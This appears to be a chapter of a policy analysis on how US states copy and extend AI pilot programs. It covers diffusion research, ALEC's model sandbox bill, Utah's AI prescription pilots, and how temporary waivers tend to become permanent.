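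A distant state might ignore a failure out of prejudice, or because the result really is less relevant to its own residents. Daniel Butler, Volden, Adam Dynes and Boris Shor separated these possibilities with experiments in national surveys of American city officials (*Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, 2017). The surveys described another city's housing policy and varied the details at random. Officials ideologically inclined against the policy were less interested in learning more about it, but stressing its success, or its adoption by members of their own party elsewhere, could overcome this reluctance. The experiments measured interest expressed in a survey, not adoption, but they show that officials judge evidence partly by who it comes from.

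The children's insurance and welfare studies covered programs whose results can be compared across states on a common scale. For example, a legislator can compare the share of poor children with insurance in Ohio and Oregon. AI pilots lack a common scale for comparing Utah's concordance rate, Pennsylvania's 95 minutes a day and Nebraska's 88,000 questions.

### The growing weight of party

*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) applied a yearly adoption model to 602 state policies from the 1950s to the 2010s. It found no evidence that larger and richer states introduced more new policies, although Walker's followers had described the leading states as larger and richer.

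To compare different kinds of influence, they built an index that runs from −1 to 1. For a state without a given policy, the index measures whether unusually many of the 15 states most similar to it in some respect have adopted that policy. If 16 states have the policy and 5 of them are among the 15 most similar, which is about what chance would produce, the index is close to 0. If 10 of the 16 are among the most similar, it is close to 1. The table shows how a rise in the index from 0 to 1 changes a state's odds of adopting in a given year, with the other kinds of similarity held constant.

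| Many of these states have adopted | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby states | × 1.4 | × 1.5 |
| States with a similar Republican vote share | × 1.1 | × 1.6 |
| States where the same party controls the whole government | No consistent effect | × 1.9 |

The influence of nearby states barely changed, while politically similar states became much more influential. The chance that a state adopts a given policy in a given year also rose from about 3% to 5%.

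Politically similar states may adopt the same policies because their voters want similar things. DellaVigna and Kim tested this by adding surveys of voters' opinions to the model, along with migration between states, which might spread information. The effect of a similar vote share shrank by almost a third, but the effect of party control barely changed. They also looked at states where one party took over the governorship and both legislative chambers. Since 1990, such takeovers have added about 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of adopting policies that the party's states favor, and have not affected neutral policies. Before 1990, they made no detectable difference.

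Medicaid expansion under the 2010 Affordable Care Act is a clear example. The federal government paid the whole cost for newly eligible people at first and 90% later. Republican-voting states tended to adopt late or not at all, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit.

None of this proves that officials ignore results. DellaVigna and Kim had no measure of effectiveness for most of the 602 policies, and they describe the adoption patterns as predictive, not causal. Among the smaller group that economists had evaluated, the role of party had grown for both effective and ineffective policies, so a good evaluation has not exempted a policy from party politics. But some of what looks like partisanship could be officials learning from sources they trust within their party networks. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) describes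 a plainer partisan mimicry, in which Republican-controlled states might copy one another on voter identification and Democratic-controlled states on cannabis.

It's unclear whether AI programs will follow party lines. Neither geography nor politics explained how some policies in the data spread. A subject can also become partisan quickly. State vaccination rules adopted since 1980 had spread without regard to party, but COVID-19 rules followed party control.

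### What officials do with evidence they already have

Officials might fail to act on good evidence because nobody has shown it to them. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Research Affects Policy*, with two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, 764 local officials, most of them mayors, could see the results of a study on early childhood programs by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average. They valued large studies more than small ones but didn't prefer studies from countries closer to Brazil's income level, which suggests that they worried more about chance than about whether a result would hold in their own towns. About a quarter didn't change their estimate of the program's effect after seeing the results.

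The other experiment measured what mayors did. Researchers invited a random 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on trials of letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and 38% of those invited came. One to two years later, 32% of the municipalities in the uninvited group were using such letters, and attending the session had raised that share by 10 percentage points. Since most invited mayors stayed away, the invitations themselves raised use by only about

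0.38 × 10 ≈ 4 points.

That is a good result for 45 minutes, but reminder letters are cheap and almost nobody campaigns against them. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well. A third group of mayors who heard only the recommendation would have tested this.

Cities don't always use evidence even from their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 American cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organization that helps governments test small changes to letters and emails. Conditions for adoption were close to ideal, because the changes were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and the results came from the city's own residents. On average, the new wording raised the share of residents who did what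 the city wanted, such as paying a bill on time, from 15% to about 17%.

Two to six years after the 73 trials, cities were using the tested wording from 20 of them (27%). The results made little difference to which changes were adopted. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had clearly worked and 25% of those that appeared to make things worse. They adopted 38% of the changes with the largest effects and 17% of those with the smallest, though chance could explain that gap.

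The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. Cities that had been sending it kept the new wording in 14 of 21 cases. When cities had created the message for the trial, they kept it in 6 of 52 cases and stopped sending anything in the rest. Researchers and staff of such units had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55. DellaVigna and colleagues consider organizational inertia the best explanation. Changing a few sentences in a routine message is easy because the message already has a budget, a schedule and someone to send it, while a new message needs all of these.

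City employees told the researchers that it would help most if leaders made the change a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful factors. Adopting every effective change would have improved the targeted outcomes by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but the cities achieved about a third of that. A state planning an AI pilot could reduce this loss by deciding in advance which office would run the tool afterward and who would pay for it.

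### When copying is reasonable

These studies can be read as showing that evidence has some influence on officials but that politics and habit usually outweigh it. The welfare experiments fit this reading, since state officials knew about them and still said other things mattered more. But copying another government can be a sensible way to save money, because its decision may be informative.

Suppose an AI tool is equally likely to work or fail. A state that adopts it gains 10 if it works and loses 10 if it fails. Utah runs a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and adopts the tool because the test came out well. Idaho sees only that Utah adopted. It should now think the tool has an 80% chance of working, so copying Utah is worth

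0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6.

Idaho could run its own test, equally accurate, before deciding. If that test came out badly, the two tests would cancel out, and Idaho would be back to even odds and gain nothing on average by adopting. So it would adopt only if its own test also came out well. Its expected gain would be

0.8 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 10 = 6,

the same as before, minus the cost of the test. Idaho should copy.

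Nevada then sees two adopters. If it assumes that each ran its own test, it will put the chance that the tool works at 94%. But Idaho tested nothing, so the chance is still 80%. Once thirty states have adopted the tool, it looks proven, but there is still one chance in five that it fails in all of them. Economists call this an informational cascade. The cascade can break if an adopter keeps measuring results and publishes a failure, and Volden's welfare study suggests that like-minded states would notice.

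Copying also makes sense only if the first state's decision depended on evidence. If Utah had adopted the tool because a company asked and the governor liked the idea, Idaho could learn nothing from that choice and would gain nothing on average by copying it. Other states can rarely tell from an announcement at the start of a pilot whether the decision depended on evidence.

### Tracing the spread of AI programs

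Researchers can apply these methods to AI laws and programs, but the small number of adoptions limits what they can find. Berry and Berry had 27 lottery adoptions over 23 years. DellaVigna and Kim left out any policy that ended with fewer than five adopters or spread for less than three years. A statistical model can't separate four mechanisms using two or three adoptions. Researchers could get a larger number by including AI laws of every kind, but they would then be mixing rules that restrict AI with programs that promote it.

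Party control alone is weak evidence of how pilots spread. Doctronic named Utah, Texas and Wyoming as having similar programs, and all three have Republican governors and legislatures. That fits party influence and a shared preference for light regulation equally well. A Democratic governor's administration ran Pennsylvania's ChatGPT pilot, and North Carolina's Republican treasurer copied it. An agency can start such a pilot without a legislative vote, so party may matter less for these pilots than for state laws.

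Shared wording, like the passages that North Carolina's report has in common with Pennsylvania's, is evidence of contact between governments. But it doesn't show whether Pennsylvania's results persuaded anyone or whether the North Carolina office would have run the pilot anyway.

Dates can at least rule out learning from results. Utah published the first results of its prescription pilot in May 2026, so those results cannot explain why any state committed to a similar program before then, though that state may have learned from Utah how to write the contract. For later decisions, a researcher could check whether the states that officials consulted were the ones with good results.

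Officials' own accounts would help most if researchers collected them quickly. Berry and Berry warned that people who shaped a policy years ago have often left or can't reliably remember why they acted. A state considering an AI program could avoid this problem by publishing its decision with a short note that lists the evidence officials read and the result that would have changed their minds.

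## Model bills, lobbying and the spread of sandboxes

Utah created the first state AI sandbox in March 2024. Within 18 months, a national network of legislators and companies had turned it into a model bill for other states, Texas and Delaware had approved sandboxes, and a senator had proposed a federal one. Utah published its first detailed pilot results eight months after that.

### From Utah's law to a model bill

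Utah's S.B. 149, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, created the state's AI office and let it relax rules for companies that sign regulatory mitigation agreements. The act also covered businesses outside the sandbox. According to *Other States' Artificial Intelligence Governance Legislation* (Nord, 2025), a memo to a Wyoming legislative committee, it made businesses liable for undisclosed uses of AI that break consumer protection law and required disclosure when people deal with AI in a licensed occupation.

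The law attracted the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose members include conservative state legislators and private companies. ALEC produces model bills, which are draft laws that its legislators can introduce in their own states. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025) describes one example. The Alliance, an advocacy group, drafted a bill against special taxes on AI, and ALEC's public and private members voted in July 2025 to adopt it as a model bill. ALEC (2026) reports that it approved 74 model policies at its 2026 annual meeting and has more than 1,000 in its library.

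ALEC (2024) says S.B. 149 "later inspired" its AI bill. In the autumn of 2024, *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, recommended the bill to legislators. R Street noted that Utah's program was running, but Utah had not yet signed an agreement with any company.

Utah's first regulatory mitigation agreement came on December 2, 2024, with ElizaChat, which was developing an app that schools could offer to teenagers to improve their mental wellness, according to the state's announcement (TechBuzz News, 2024). ElizaChat had to refer severe cases to trusted adults. If the app held conversations that legally require a therapist's license, the company had 30 days to correct the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

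The pilot was supposed to measure how well the app detects mental health risks and how reliably it passes them on. Those results would be useful, but the Utah Office of AI Policy's *ElizaChat* page still gave none in June 2026. Around May 2025, the office's director, Zach Boyd, told Government Technology in an interview (*Utah AI Policy Office Director*) that the company was sharing data and that the office had found this educational. Utah's officials may therefore have known more than they published, but legislators elsewhere could not have read the unpublished information.

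The table sets each step in the spread of sandboxes beside what Utah's AI pilots had shown by then.

| Date | Step | Evidence from Utah's AI pilots |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Utah enacts S.B. 149 | None, because no pilot existed |
| By autumn 2024 | ALEC writes its model act | None, because no company had signed an agreement |
| June 2025 | Texas enacts a sandbox as part of a broader AI law | Two agreements, with ElizaChat and a dental company, and no published results |
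| July 2025 | Delaware approves a plan for a sandbox for AI agents | The same |
| September 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz introduces the federal SANDBOX Act | The same |
| April 2026 | Utah's leaders urge Congress to copy the program | Prescription pilot under way, with no published rate of agreement between doctors and the AI |
| May 2026 | | First detailed results from the prescription pilot |

By March 2025 the Texas legislature was already considering a sandbox, in a bill that came before the one it enacted. ElizaChat's agreement was then three months old.

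The SANDBOX Act would let the White House's science office temporarily waive federal rules for AI developers. Chris Koopman, who runs the Utah-based Abundance Institute, called it "definitely a Utah model" in the Deseret News (2026). Representative Mike Kennedy of Utah hoped that the administration would "lift the template that already is working". The state published its first figures on the prescription AI's performance a month later.

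### What the dates rule out

None of these governments could have relied on outcome data from Utah's AI pilots, but legislators could have looked at evidence from other sandboxes. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* lists ten states that had launched sandboxes of some kind, including Arizona, Florida and Kentucky. Most of those sandboxes had nothing to do with AI, but legislators could have asked whether companies had applied to them, whether customers had been harmed, and whether the states had changed any rules afterward. The answers would help in designing an AI sandbox, though they wouldn't show whether a chatbot can safely talk to a depressed teenager.

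Kennedy's phrase may also be fair if he meant the office's process rather than any product. Utah's office has helped write laws. The best example is H.B. 452, a 2025 law that limits what mental health chatbots can do with users' data and gives some legal protection to companies that develop them responsibly. But the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Work* credits that law to research and consultation. According to the office's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024), it had surveyed licensed professionals and met with panels and focus groups, and about 5% of Utah's therapists had reported clients harmed by AI. The legislature passed H.B. 452 about three months after the ElizaChat agreement, so the pilot can't have contributed much outcome data.

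This suggests that a state could get much of what Utah's office has delivered by hiring a few people to study AI, without waiving any rules. Advocates tend to credit the research and the waivers together. An article on the website Utah Policy cited "the success of companies like ElizaChat" as a sign that the waiver program works, but gave no figures.

The dates also don't show that sandboxes are a bad idea or that ALEC caused any state to adopt one. We have to compare the laws themselves to investigate ALEC's influence.

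### What ALEC copied and what Texas changed

ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* takes much of its text from Utah's 2024 law. The definition of regulatory mitigation is the same in both, as are nearly all of the five tests a company must pass to get it. But ALEC left out the parts of S.B. 149 that apply to businesses outside the sandbox, including the liability rule that Nord described. A state that enacted ALEC's act as written would adopt Utah's waivers but not its new consumer protections.

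ALEC also added a requirement that the new office list existing state rules on AI, which would help any legislature. The act's opening section declares that regulators have historically responded to new technology in "panicked and misguided" ways, which is an odd way to start a program meant to find out which rules are necessary.

The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) has since rewritten the state's law, effective May 2026. Texas's program, as ETO describes it, differs from both versions of the Utah law.

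| | Utah, 2024 | ALEC's model | Utah since May 2026 | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Commerce department | Attorney general's office | Commerce department | Information technology department |
| First term | Up to 12 months | Up to 12 months | Up to 12 months | 3 years |
| Extensions | One of 12 months | One of 12 months | Up to two of 12 months | Possible |
| Reporting by companies | Immediate reports of harm, plus what the agreement requires | The same | What the agreement requires, with regular state audits | Every three months |

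A Utah pilot can now last three years, the same as a first term in Texas, but Utah's office must decide twice during that time whether to continue it. Texas gets a steadier supply of data because a company that stays for three years must submit about 12 reports. The Texas department must also report to the legislature each year on how the tested systems performed.

Utah's amendments also deleted a sentence, still in ALEC's act, that required the office to work with companies to "establish benchmarks and assess outcomes". Regular audits may be worth more than a vague duty to assess, and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that clinical tools ordinarily have to reach a numeric rate of agreement with clinicians before oversight loosens. But setting such benchmarks is no longer a legal duty, so a later director could drop the practice more easily.

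The expiry date in ALEC's model act would make evidence harder to collect. The act lapses a year after enactment, with an option to extend it for one more year. Utah's 2024 law was also due to expire after a year, but in March 2025 the legislature extended it to July 2027, according to ETO's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA*. Utah took almost nine months to sign its first agreement and more than two years to publish detailed results. A state that kept ALEC's deadline and moved at Utah's pace would lose its sandbox before it published detailed results.

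### Measuring influence by matching text

Researchers use software similar to plagiarism detectors to look for the influence of model bills. A simple version lists every run of five consecutive words in each text and counts how many from one text also appear in the other.

The method is sensitive to small edits. Utah's law and ALEC's act share a 20-word phrase about the program's purpose, except that Utah's office is to study "risks, benefits" and ALEC's "benefits, risks". A 20-word phrase has 16 runs of five words. Swapping the fifth and sixth words breaks six of them, so the match falls to

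10/16 ≈ 63%,

although anyone reading the two phrases would see that one came from the other. A legislator who reworded the whole act could bring the score close to zero and still owe every idea in it to ALEC.

In the largest search for copied bills, a 2019 investigation, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared nearly a million bills with known model legislation. They found that over eight years legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, and more than 2,100 of them became law. The model bills came from industry and from both conservative and liberal groups.

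Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014) that legislators relied most on ALEC's bills where they had little time, money and staff to write their own. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2019), Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray found that less professional legislatures also copied more text from other states' laws. Copying therefore often reflects a shortage of staff, which also makes it harder for legislators to check whether the copied policy worked.

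A match between a state bill and ALEC's model bill has several possible explanations. Both may derive from an older law, such as one of the earlier sandboxes. The model may also have come second, as it did with Utah's S.B. 149, so a search that ignored dates would wrongly count Utah as having copied ALEC. A legislator may also have planned to propose a sandbox anyway and used ALEC's draft to save work. In that case, ALEC would have changed what the sandbox contains, for example by leaving out Utah's consumer protections, but not the number of sandboxes.

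Small differences between the ALEC and Utah texts could help trace the origins of later bills. A bill that refers to "benefits, risks" and puts the office under the attorney general probably came through ALEC. One that refers to "risks, benefits" and puts the office in a commerce department probably came straight from Utah. Texas's main features match neither, which suggests that its legislators wrote their own version or borrowed from another source, though they may still have got the idea from Utah.

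### Who gains from a sandbox

Agreements give companies a legal way into a market. Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored S.B. 149, told the Deseret News that the prescription agreement had attracted an influx of businesses. An agreement can also help a company win customers. Notes attached to the Utah office's 2024 report list "a sense of safety for school districts to move forward" among the benefits. By law, participation is not a state endorsement, but a school district could easily treat it as one.

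Companies also try to shape the rules that apply outside sandboxes. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies were trying to write state chatbot safety rules that exempted some of their main products. The Deseret News reported that a bill to penalize chatbots for harmful conversations with minors failed in Utah's 2026 session after overwhelming opposition from industry representatives.

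Researchers could use lobbying disclosures to check whether companies in pilots also pushed for the laws that authorized them. They would look for payments to lobbyists before each vote and for bills on the same subject as the company's later application. These records would be incomplete, because disclosure rules vary by state and a company can benefit from a sandbox law even if it left the lobbying to a group like ALEC.

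For ALEC, Americans for Prosperity and R Street, sandboxes are part of a larger program of lighter regulation. ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) offers the sandbox bill alongside six other policies, including limits on government restrictions on computing and a ban on special AI taxes, but also two bills against sexual deepfakes. These groups believe in the program, and some of their corporate supporters would profit from it. Their support doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass; Americans for Prosperity acknowledged in its playbook that no state had enacted the ban on AI taxes.

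Support for sandboxes extends beyond free-market groups. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, criticized the Trump administration's plan to override state AI laws with something weaker, but he told the Deseret News that a federal version of Utah's sandbox could be a compromise that protects consumers.

The opponents have interests too. Most members of a medical board are doctors, and a rule that only licensed clinicians can renew prescriptions protects doctors' income as well as patients. The Utah board's April letter also concerned its authority, since officials had launched the pilot without consulting it. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that doing business outside the board's public meetings sidestepped the intent of the state's open-meetings law. Public Citizen earns nothing from prescriptions, but it raises money as a critic of corporate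 power, and its supporters would probably not expect it to endorse an AI company.

Knowing a group's interests helps a legislator decide which of its claims to check first, but all of them still need checking. Members of the medical board had a professional stake in the dispute, but they were right that flecainide, a heart drug, didn't belong on Doctronic's list. The office has removed it, along with butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. It also changed the contract so that doctors must approve renewals in advance for each group of drugs until 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled, and a working group from the board now reviews new proposals. Supporters of the pilot had not proposed any of this in the original contract.

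### Why a legislature might copy anyway

By ALEC's count, legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, up from about 130 in 2023. Utah's legislature meets in regular session for 45 days a year, and Texas's for 140 days every two years. Legislators who also have other jobs can't study what every state has tried, so a network that gives them a working draft and a person to call saves them a lot of time.

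Such a network passes on only what it favors. Neutral staff can present competing approaches, as Nord's six-page memo did. It covered Colorado's strict rules for high-risk AI, Utah's waivers, and a Virginia bill that the governor had vetoed, along with his reasons. It gave no results from Utah's program because there were none, but a legislator who read it would at least have learned that the states disagreed.

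The best argument for adopting a sandbox without results is that running one is a way to get results. Utah's office says that its program exists to answer questions "with evidence instead of guesswork" (Utah Office of AI Policy's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*). Requiring proof that a pilot works before allowing any pilot would be circular. Waiting for another state's results can also mean a long delay. If Texas had put off its 2025 decision until Utah had results, its legislature could not have taken up the question in a regular session until January 2027.

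I find this argument convincing for a small sandbox with good measurement, but much less so for a copy that keeps the waivers and drops the measurement. By late 2026, Utah's program had published detailed results for one product, with no comparison group, which is a reason to improve the design before copying it. The Utah Legislature's *AI in Education Grant Amendments* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have created another sandbox for public schools and limited the state school board's role in approving pilots. Its sponsors could have first asked for the results of the ElizaChat pilot in the schools that used it.

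ALEC could also amend its draft AI act, as it amended three of its existing model policies in 2026. The new version could restore the consumer protections, give pilots enough time to finish, and require each company to publish its results compared with those of a comparison group. Legislatures with few staff would then copy those requirements as readily as they copy the waivers.

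## How temporary programs become permanent

A pilot can also grow inside the state that started it, and by the time its results arrive, too many people may rely on it for officials to stop it easily. This usually happens gradually, and none of the steps requires anyone to decide that the pilot succeeded. More people use the tool, and the agency and the supplier reorganize their work around it. The permission comes up for renewal before the evaluation is finished, officials add new uses, and eventually the legislature writes the exemption into law.

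### What officials knew when the pilots grew

The table shows how three states expanded their AI programs in 2026, and which results from their own pilots they had at the time.

| Date | Expansion | Results in hand |
|---|---|---|
| April | Pennsylvania goes from 175 pilot users to 3,000, with 6,500 more in training | Employees' estimates of time saved, from a pilot that ended a year earlier |
| April | Utah lets a second company, Legion Health, renew psychiatric drugs | Doctronic's first monthly reports, with no published agreement rate |
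| September | Nebraska takes its motor-vehicle chatbot statewide | Counts of questions and referrals, and fewer calls "in some areas" |
| October | Utah approves three more companies, one of which may start new prescriptions | Five months of Doctronic's results, as judged by its own doctors |

Pennsylvania at least finished its pilot and published a report before expanding it. The state's head of user experience research told Nihill that it had begun with the lowest-risk uses. But relying on user reports becomes harder to justify as the program grows. At the license price of $40 a month assumed earlier, 175 licenses cost $84,000 a year and 9,500 cost about $4.6 million. Assigning licenses by lottery among the 6,500 employees in training would have cost little by comparison.

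Nebraska moved faster. StateScoop reports that the pilot ran through August and that the state announced the statewide rollout on September 1, so officials almost certainly decided before they had the full figures. The motor-vehicle department is also expanding its use of a different Tyler Technologies product, which will check vehicle identification numbers in nearly 500,000 motor carrier records. The chatbot's popularity doesn't show how accurately that product reads records. The department could measure its accuracy by checking a few hundred records by hand.

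Utah's growth is harder to judge because each new company runs its own small test. Legion's agreement, covered in April in TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026), has the pass marks that Doctronic's contract lacked. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time over the first 250 requests, and more than 99% of the time over the next 1,000. That allows at most 4 disagreements in the first stage and 9 in the second. Doctronic's reported rate of disagreement on renewals would produce about 22 in the first stage.

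The October approvals went beyond renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how Nolla Health's AI selects topical acne treatments for adults from a preapproved list. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes on its own for 500 patients while a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor reviews a weekly sample. The other two companies, August AI (prescription refills) and Expect Fitness (pelvic floor therapy), had not started by early October. The state also signed contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test AI tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

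Doctronic's results couldn't justify Nolla's pilot, because choosing an acne treatment from a photograph is a different task from renewing a blood-pressure drug. The evidence on Nolla came from the company, which reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. For pilots of this kind, the Utah Office of AI Policy requires at least 95% agreement before a doctor stops approving prescriptions in advance. If the state measured agreement on 100 cases, an AI with a true agreement rate of 96% would fall short about one time in five by chance. So the rule could stop a pilot if the state enforces it.

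The program as a whole may be growing faster than the state can study it. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals. If the office approved all of them and each company filed a monthly report, officials would have 480 reports a year to read, more than nine a week.

### Why dependence makes withdrawal costly

Suppose a state call center with 50 employees adds a chatbot and lets 10 people go. If the chatbot later turns out to give bad answers, the state can't just switch it off, because too few employees remain to answer the phones. Hiring and training 10 replacements might take six months. The old records may be gone too, and once every office has the chatbot, the state has no office without one to compare against. Individual users also become attached to a tool, as METR found when some programmers refused to join a study that might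 make them work without AI.

In *Policy Persistence* (1999), the economists Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris modeled the suppliers' side. A government introduces a policy that benefits certain firms, which then spend money to take advantage of it. That spending makes the policy worth more to them, so they will fight harder to keep it than they would have to get it. A policy can therefore survive in conditions under which the same government would never have introduced it.

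Suppose a waiver is worth 3 a year to a company and normally puts a burden of 5 on the public in risk and supervision. Officials who weigh the two equally would refuse it. During a doctor shortage, the burden falls to 2 because patients have fewer alternatives, and officials grant the waiver for a year. The company hires local doctors and connects its software to the state's pharmacies, so it would now lose 7 if the waiver ended. When the shortage ends, the public burden returns to 5, but officials keep the waiver because the company's loss would be larger.

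Keeping a pilot's waiver in place may be the right choice once the company has spent money on the project, but the company would have spent less if it had believed the waiver would end after a year. A state therefore benefits from a reputation for ending pilots on time, though that reputation would also discourage some companies from applying.

Under Utah's law, the office may terminate an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right in it. Those terms don't make it politically easier to end a pilot, but for Doctronic the political difficulty is probably still small. Its software works as well in other states, it had few patients as of the autumn, and no renewal lasts more than 90 days, so patients would have some time to find a doctor. Ending the service would be much harder if it had 50,000 patients, many of them without a regular doctor. The companies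 behind the 40 proposals also have an interest in keeping the sandbox, whatever happens to any one pilot.

### Experiments that influence the next government

*Preemptive Policy Experimentation* (2014), by Steven Callander and Patrick Hummel, explains why a government might run an experiment it would otherwise not want. In the model, an officeholder who expects to lose power tries a policy in order to influence the successor. The successor isn't legally bound to keep the policy but now knows how it turns out, while the alternatives remain risky.

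In a simplified example, a governor values the existing law at 10, supervised AI prescribing at 7, and full deregulation at 0. His likely successor values the existing law at 0. She thinks deregulation is equally likely to be worth 10 or −2 to her, an average of 4, and supervised AI prescribing is equally likely to be worth 8 or −2, an average of 3. With no further information, she will deregulate.

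If the governor runs a supervised pilot first and it goes well, his successor will keep it because it gives her a certain payoff of 8. If it goes badly, she will deregulate, as she would have done without the pilot (leaving aside anything it might teach her about deregulation). The governor loses 3 from the pilot while he is in office but has an even chance of gaining 7 afterward, an expected gain of 3.5. He therefore runs the pilot, although he would have left the law alone if he had expected to stay in office.

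In this example, the pilot's result is accurate and the successor responds to it sensibly, but she has evidence about only one option. An AI pilot can have this effect even if nobody planned it. Utah's slides list four "long-term regulatory hypotheses" for medical AI: working under a physician's supervision, a license earned through something like a residency, approval through clinical trials, and oversight of the system throughout its life. All four allow AI to practice in some form. The old rule applies again if a pilot ends and nobody acts, but the state is not testing other ways to solve the same problem, such as letting pharmacists extend routine prescriptions for longer. Testing that alongside the AI pilots would give the next legislature evidence about two options.

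### Utah rewrites its law

The Utah Legislature passed H.B. 320 in its 2026 session, which ended in March, about two months before the state published Doctronic's first results. The act allows a second extension and requires the office to decide on each extension before the current term ends. It doesn't require the office to see a final evaluation first, although the office may set its own criteria for extensions.

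The act also made several smaller changes that widen the program:

- An agreement used to have to limit the number and types of users and where the company could operate. Those limits are now optional.
- The office no longer has to consider how relevant a company's product is to the questions the state wants to study.
- Courts, public schools and local governments can now join agreements that relax their own rules.
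- The definition of an agreement now expressly covers letting a company use AI "despite a law or rule" that might prevent it. The old definition mentioned restitution, time to fix violations, reduced fines and other tailored terms.

The last change wrote Utah's existing practice into law, since the state had agreed months earlier not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic. Together, the changes make the program look more like a system of temporary licenses and less like a laboratory. But the new audits are an improvement, and the office's annual report to legislators must now cover every agreement it signs.

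The program itself also has an end date, which legislators have already moved once, to July 1, 2027. The bill that moved it, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), made no other change, and the state had published no pilot results when the bill passed.

H.B. 320 did not change the law's 2027 expiration date, so legislators will probably have to decide whether to renew it in the session that begins in January. Nolla's pilot runs until October 5, 2027, three months after the law expires. If legislators let the law lapse, the office supervising Nolla will close before the pilot ends. If they renew it, they will decide without Nolla's full results, and probably with few results from August AI and Expect Fitness. The office's annual report, due by November 30, could fill some of the gap by including the results so far.

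### Arizona's demonstration since 1982

Arizona was the last state to join Medicaid, in October 1982, and did so under a section 1115 waiver. It paid private health plans a fixed monthly amount per patient and made the plans compete for contracts, while other states mostly paid doctors and hospitals for each service. The program is still a demonstration 44 years later, and its current approval runs to September 2027.

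Arizona hired a private company to run its Medicaid program, but costs overran and the state took over the job in 1984. Officials fixed the program instead of ending it, and independent researchers studied it for years. Nelda McCall and colleagues found in *Managed Medicaid Cost Savings* (1994) that it had cost less than a conventional program would have. GAO reached a similar conclusion in 1995 and credited competition among the plans. Much of the rest of the country later moved Medicaid patients into managed care, and in 1997 Congress let states require it for most patients without a waiver.

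Many people judge Arizona's program a success, with good reason. But Arizona had never run an ordinary Medicaid program, so evaluators had to use other states' experience to estimate what one would have cost. That gets harder the longer the program lasts, and nobody can now say with much confidence what conventional Medicaid in Arizona would have cost in 2026.

Arizona also expanded the program, adding long-term care at the end of the 1980s and help with housing for some patients in its 2022 renewal. The early evaluations don't show whether these additions work. Each renewal therefore combines a question researchers largely answered decades ago with new ones that may go unanswered for years, as GAO found in other states. It would be clearer to make the settled part permanent and run the additions as separate demonstrations with their own deadlines.

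Supporters of AI pilots can take some comfort from Arizona, where a temporary program lasted without being a mistake. But independent researchers studied that program early and repeatedly, while Utah had only begun an outside evaluation when it started asking for help with the 40 proposals.

### Programs that governments cut back

New York City launched an AI chatbot for business owners in October 2023 and called it a pilot. In March 2024 The Markup, a news outlet, tested it and got answers that could have led businesses to break the law, including that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online, and the city added warnings. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 and said that month he would shut it down, calling it unusable and citing the city's budget gap.

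The city took 22 months to act on a failure that was public, easy to understand and easy for anyone to reproduce. The chatbot had no end date to force a decision, and because the city ran it, no outside regulator could withdraw permission. Adams had also promoted it, which put him in the position of Campbell's "trapped" administrator. Mamdani could end it without admitting a mistake, and probably few businesses relied on it.

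California acted faster on driverless cars, although far more people depend on them. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits in stages, can suspend them, and requires companies to report collisions. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, owned by General Motors, about three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in 2024.

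In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

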